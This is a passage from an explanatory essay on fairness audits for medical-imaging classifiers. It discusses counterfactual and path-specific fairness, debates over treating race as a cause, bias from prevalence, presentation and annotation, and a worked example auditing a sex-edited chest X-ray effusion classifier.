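P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every value a′. Here A is the protected attribute, X is everything else recorded about the person, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction in the counterfactual in which A is a′.

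The definition applies to individuals. Kusner and colleagues reject a weaker version that compares only averages, because a system could satisfy it while treating half of the people worse and the other half better. If an audit finds 60 flips in each direction, the classifier therefore violates the definition, even though the net shift is zero.

A classifier can violate the definition without identifying the patient's group. In the first section's example, a person's lungs are 3 cm taller as a man than as a woman. Suppose a disease shrinks the lungs, and a classifier reports it whenever they are less than 23 cm tall. The classifier would report no disease for a man with 25 cm lungs, but as a woman he would have 22 cm lungs and it would report disease. A classifier with limits of 24 cm for men and 21 cm for women would report no disease in either case. This second classifier is fairer, even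 though it has to identify the patient's sex.

Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges that group. In a linear model, adding race to the calculation removes the overcharge.

The definition is too strict when the attribute causes the disease. Even a perfect classifier would violate it for the healthy 40-year-olds in the earlier example who would have an effusion at 80. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence in lending, where people may default because employers discriminated against them. In medicine, satisfying the definition would mean ignoring real illness. *SPARC* (2024) raises a similar objection for diseases that occur mainly in one sex.

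### Which paths a diagnosis may follow

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) relaxes counterfactual fairness by counting a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the attribute been different only along the unfair paths of the causal graph. To compute the counterfactual decision, one passes the new value of the attribute along the unfair paths and the original value along all the others, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains. If every path counts as unfair, this is ordinary counterfactual fairness.

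The usual example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s. Women had a lower overall acceptance rate than men, largely because they applied to more competitive departments. Kusner and colleagues consider it acceptable for sex to affect admission through the choice of department, but not directly. The mathematical analysis takes this moral judgement as an input.

For an effusion classifier, a hospital might judge the paths as follows.

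| Path | May the diagnosis follow it? |
|---|---|
| Age → effusion → visible fluid | Yes |
| Age → appearance of the bones and aorta | Only if the hospital wants age to count as a risk factor |
| Sex → breast tissue → fluid harder to see | The output may become less certain, but the tissue is not evidence for or against fluid |
| Sex → chest size | Only to judge the lungs and fluid relative to the size of the chest |
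| Race → insurance → late arrival → more fluid | Yes, because the patient really has more fluid, however unjust the cause |
| Race → scanner or view | No |

The second row causes the most difficulty. In the earlier example, the prevalence of effusion was 10 percent at age 40 and 30 percent at age 80. If an X-ray shows a faint shadow that is three times as likely with an effusion as without one, the odds of an effusion are 3 × 10/90 at age 40 and 3 × 30/70 at age 80, or probabilities of 25 and 56 percent. At a threshold of 0.5, a well-calibrated classifier would give the two patients different diagnoses for the same shadow. An audit that changes age and holds disease fixed would count this as a flip.

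If changing only the signs of age in an X-ray changes the prediction, whether that is a fault depends on how the hospital uses the output. If staff treat the output as the patient's probability of disease, it should take age into account. If a radiologist treats it as a reading of the image and then considers age separately, age is counted twice. In that case, the hospital should require the output to stay the same when only the signs of age change.

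The same arithmetic is harder to defend for race. The effusion rates in MIMIC-CXR are 27 percent for White patients and 16 percent for Black patients. At those rates, the faint shadow would give a White patient a 53 percent probability of effusion and a Black patient a 36 percent probability, so only the White patient would get a positive result. If the rates differ because of missed diagnoses or because of who gets an X-ray, the classifier would carry that difference over to new patients.

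### Can race be a cause?

Some researchers deny that it makes sense to change a person's race while keeping everything else the same. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) criticise the assumption of modularity, which is that each arrow in a causal graph represents a separate mechanism that one can change without affecting the others.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex and race, as social categories, partly consist of their supposed effects. They compare these categories with religion. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in the Pope's infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, though a graph might show them as effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics gave up this practice and belief, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, so nobody can isolate an effect of being Catholic apart from them. In the Berkeley example, the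 idea that mathematics is for men is part of the social meaning of sex, so the choice of department is not a separate path through which sex can fairly affect admission.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, compare three accounts of race. If races do not exist, as sceptics hold, there is nothing to change. If history and political power created them, it is doubtful that a person's race can be changed while the rest of their life stays the same. Changing race in a counterfactual is straightforward only if race is a set of biological traits, a view that Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated.

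Kusner and colleagues defend treating race as a cause. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if doing all of them together is not. For example, an experimenter who randomises the names on job applications changes the race that employers perceive. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people do not agree on what perceived race is either, so researchers must first say which conception they are using and why.

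Narrower readings avoid some of these problems. In *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) consider how much of a racial inequality would remain if socioeconomic conditions were equal across groups, which requires no change to anyone's race. Their *Rejoinder* (2014) adds that the estimate's meaning depends on whether researchers adjust for early-life or later-life conditions. A stronger reading concerns the joint effect of physical traits such as skin colour, the parents' physical traits, genetic background and cultural context. It requires assuming that one could, at least hypothetically, manipulate all of these.

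Experiments on discrimination involve a narrower claim. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* gives the example of randomly assigning a race to fictitious patients and comparing clinicians' diagnoses. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* likewise holds that well-designed experiments can detect at least some kinds of discrimination, even though the causal status of race is complicated.

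### What a race-edited X-ray can mean

If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann or Kasirzadeh and Smart are right, a race-edited X-ray is only an image with different features, not a picture of how the patient would have looked as a member of another race. On VanderWeele and Robinson's first reading, the relevant image would show the patient's chest after a life in different social conditions, perhaps with earlier treatment. The published generators cannot produce this image because their graphs contain no socioeconomic variables. The stronger reading would require data on ancestry and upbringing that X-ray collections lack.

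Two of the X-ray studies in earlier sections claim less for their edits. *AI alignment in medical imaging* defines self-reported race as a social, political and legal construct and calls its own intervention on race a "purely computational manipulation". Xing and colleagues, who change age and sex but not race, describe their edits as queries about appearance. On this reading, a race-edited X-ray has the features that distinguish, say, Black patients' X-rays from White patients' in the training data, among patients who are alike in the variables the generator holds fixed.

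This modest reading is the easiest to defend, and it is enough to test a classifier that receives only the image. The comparison with job applications is limited, though, because an experimenter who swaps a name knows what has changed, while nobody knows exactly which features of an X-ray indicate race. *AI alignment in medical imaging* assumes that imaging conditions are independent of race, but the view and other acquisition settings appear to provide some of the information about race. A race edit may therefore also change the apparent view or scanner.

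A flip caused by the view still matters to patients, but it needs a different remedy. Suppose changing race flips more diagnoses than the null intervention does, by 8 percentage points when the graph omits the view and by 3 when the graph includes the view and the view is held fixed. Most of the extra flips then probably come from the view, and the hospital should start with how the classifier handles bedside X-rays. The auditor should report that the diagnosis changed with image features associated with recorded race, and name the variables held fixed. The report should not say that the diagnosis would have changed had the patient been White, because the audit can't show that.

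### The case against demanding invariance

*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) argues against trying to avoid these questions by training a network whose features contain no information about the patient's group. Such a network must give positive results equally often in every group, which causes errors whenever prevalence differs. If 27 percent of one group and 16 percent of the other have an effusion, and the classifier labels q percent of each group positive, it is wrong for at least |27 − q| percent of the first group and |16 − q| percent of the second. These errors add up to at least 11 percentage points for any q.

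A weaker requirement is that, among patients with the disease, the features have the same distribution in each group, and likewise among patients without it. This gives equal error rates, but it generally prevents calibration within each group. It can also force a network to treat similar patients differently. Suppose 40 percent of women's effusions are small, compared with 20 percent of men's, and a good classifier gives small effusions a score of 0.6 and large ones 0.9. To match the distribution of men's scores while leaving those scores unchanged, the classifier would have to give half of the women with small effusions a score of 0.9.

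Petersen and colleagues note that the underlying worry is that similar patients might get different predictions. Counterfactual invariance addresses this more directly, but someone still has to choose which causal paths to include. Birth sex affects torso shape, tissue, organ size and the way disease appears. If all of these change, the male version of a woman's X-ray may also show a more typically male form of the disease, even if the auditor holds a yes-or-no effusion label fixed.

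They add that encoding group membership can help. A network might learn a continuous measure of the anatomy relevant to a diagnosis, which could suit mixed-race or nonbinary patients better than fixed categories. They call this scenario highly idealised.

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* shows that, under plausible conditions, a counterfactually fair predictor is the most accurate one in a population without the bias, so a loss of accuracy on biased test data would not count against it. The 2024 study by Yang and colleagues also found that choosing networks with weaker encoding led to smaller gaps at new hospitals on average. Even Petersen and colleagues accept that discouraging unnecessarily strong encoding may help, and they recommend methods such as Brown and colleagues' if the aim is to prevent shortcuts.

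Their objections are convincing against a rule that a network must not encode race or sex, but they do not rule out a narrower test of whether the output changes along a path the hospital has declared improper.

### Three causes of bias and their remedies

The right remedy depends on why the training data link a group with a diagnosis. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between differences in prevalence, presentation (how the same disease looks) and annotation (how people or programs label it). Each kind of difference can be acceptable or unacceptable.

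| Difference | Acceptable example | Unacceptable example | Remedy when unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to a skin clinic distorts how common a disease appears in each race group | Collect more data, resample, or train features that hide the attribute |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their tissue differs | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound later in their illness | Collect better data, as there is no known general fix |
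| Annotation | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis on a scan | A program labels reports less accurately in one language | Relabel the images by one consistent standard |

Within each row, an auditor cannot distinguish the acceptable case from the unacceptable one using data alone. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the classifier in a setting without bias. If the link between group and diagnosis would persist there, it is probably acceptable, and ordinary training is suitable. Giving the classifier the patient's age or sex may even help. They also recommend consulting a medical ethicist.

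The wrong remedy can leave most of the problem in place. Suppose 200 of 1,000 men's X-rays and 100 of 1,000 women's are labelled with an effusion. The rates may differ because the hospital X-rayed more healthy women. If the classifier will be used where effusions are equally common in both sexes, counting each woman's X-ray that has an effusion label 2.25 times corrects the imbalance. It raises the women's rate to 225 of 1,125, or 20 percent, the same as the men's.

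Suppose instead that women had as many effusions as men and radiologists missed half of them. The same weighting would still leave 100 women's effusions labelled as healthy. Among women's images that show fluid, the share labelled correctly would rise from 50 percent to 69 percent (225 of 325), compared with 100 percent for men. The classifier would still learn to discount fluid in women, and correcting the labels would require reading the images again.

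Jones and colleagues conclude that every fairness measure and remedy depends on causal and ethical assumptions, because each method suits only some causes. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) repeats this conclusion and expresses doubt that medical imaging can have a standard set of fairness methods, because patients, equipment and diagnostic routines vary too much.

### Passing the counterfactual test with a gap

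A classifier can give each person the same answer after their apparent sex is changed in an image and still perform very differently for men and women. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) showed this with photographs of faces. They used an image editor to change signs of sex such as facial hair and jawline, and five people removed the poor edits, leaving 230 images from one collection and 144 from another.

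The table shows results for classifiers that recognise blond hair. The gap is the largest difference between the sexes in how often the classifier gives a particular answer for photographs with the same true label.

| Training | Answers changed with sex | Answers changed with hair length | Gap between sexes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 points | 95.5% |
| Penalty for responding to sex | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 points | 94.1% |
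| Revised method | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 points | 93.1% |

The penalty made the classifier respond less to sex, but the gap grew slightly. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which correlate with sex in the photographs but are not caused by the physical traits they edited. The edits were meant to leave hair length unchanged, so the penalty did not discourage the classifier from using it. They prove that, if sex has no link to the true label, a counterfactually fair classifier's gap is limited by how strongly it responds to such correlated features. Their revised method reduced the gap considerably by also keeping the classifier close to an ordinarily trained one, which responded less to hair length.

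The exact figures are weak evidence about X-rays. They come from only 230 edited photographs, so 2.5 percent is about six. But the X-ray view could play the same role as hair length. If one race group has more bedside X-rays, an audit that changes race and holds the view fixed may find no changed predictions, even though the classifier performs worse for that group because it handles bedside X-rays badly.

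### Combining the gap and the audit

The auditor therefore needs both results. In the table below, "reliance" means that the output changes more than it does under a null intervention, on images that passed the checks and with disease held fixed.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next check | Reasonable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap and reliance | A shortcut, biased training labels, or the use of a real risk factor | Repeat the audit with view and lung size fixed, and have radiologists reread labels in both groups | If the path is improper, correct its cause and retrain, and limit the classifier's use until then |
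| Gap, no reliance | Different prevalence or severity, poor images or labels in one group, or a correlated feature such as the view | Compare AUC and calibration, match the groups on age and view, and reread test labels | Review the threshold, collect better data or improve the handling of that view |
| Reliance, no gap | The reliance offsets another difference, or the test labels contain the same bias | Reread test labels and measure the gap at another hospital | Keep a justified correction for anatomy, otherwise retrain, and repeat the audit before moving the classifier |
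| Neither | No large problem, or tests too weak to find one | Check the confidence intervals and whether the audit detects a known added bias | Use the classifier with continued monitoring, and report the smallest effect that the audit could detect |

In an invented example, a hospital tests an effusion classifier on 1,200 men and 1,200 women, including 400 of each with an effusion label. The classifier detects 352 of the men's effusions (88 percent) and 320 of the women's (80 percent). The gap is 8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 13 points.

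The auditor regenerates the X-rays of the 400 men with effusions as X-rays of women. The classifier's diagnosis changes from positive to negative for 44 of them and from negative to positive for 12, so its sensitivity falls by 8 percentage points. The null intervention changes 6 diagnoses in each direction, which leaves sensitivity the same. The case therefore belongs in the first row, and changing sex alone produces a loss as large as the gap.

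Radiologists then compare the 44 newly negative images with their null images. In 41 pairs, they see the same amount of fluid equally clearly, so neither a faulty generator nor breast tissue explains most of the changed predictions. They also reread 200 men's and 200 women's training X-rays labelled "no effusion". They find fluid in 4 of the men's images and 14 of the women's, which points to biased annotation.

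If the test labels have the same error rates, about 16 of the 800 men and 56 of the 800 women without an effusion label actually have fluid. The classifier's true sensitivity is then between 85 and 88 percent for men and between 70 and 82 percent for women, depending on how many of these cases it detects. The true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 18 percentage points.

The hospital should have the test images reread before measuring the gap again, and the training images relabelled before retraining the classifier. Resampling would not correct the missed effusions, and a separate threshold for women would be based on faulty labels. Until the new classifier passes both tests, a negative output should not move a woman's X-ray down the queue.
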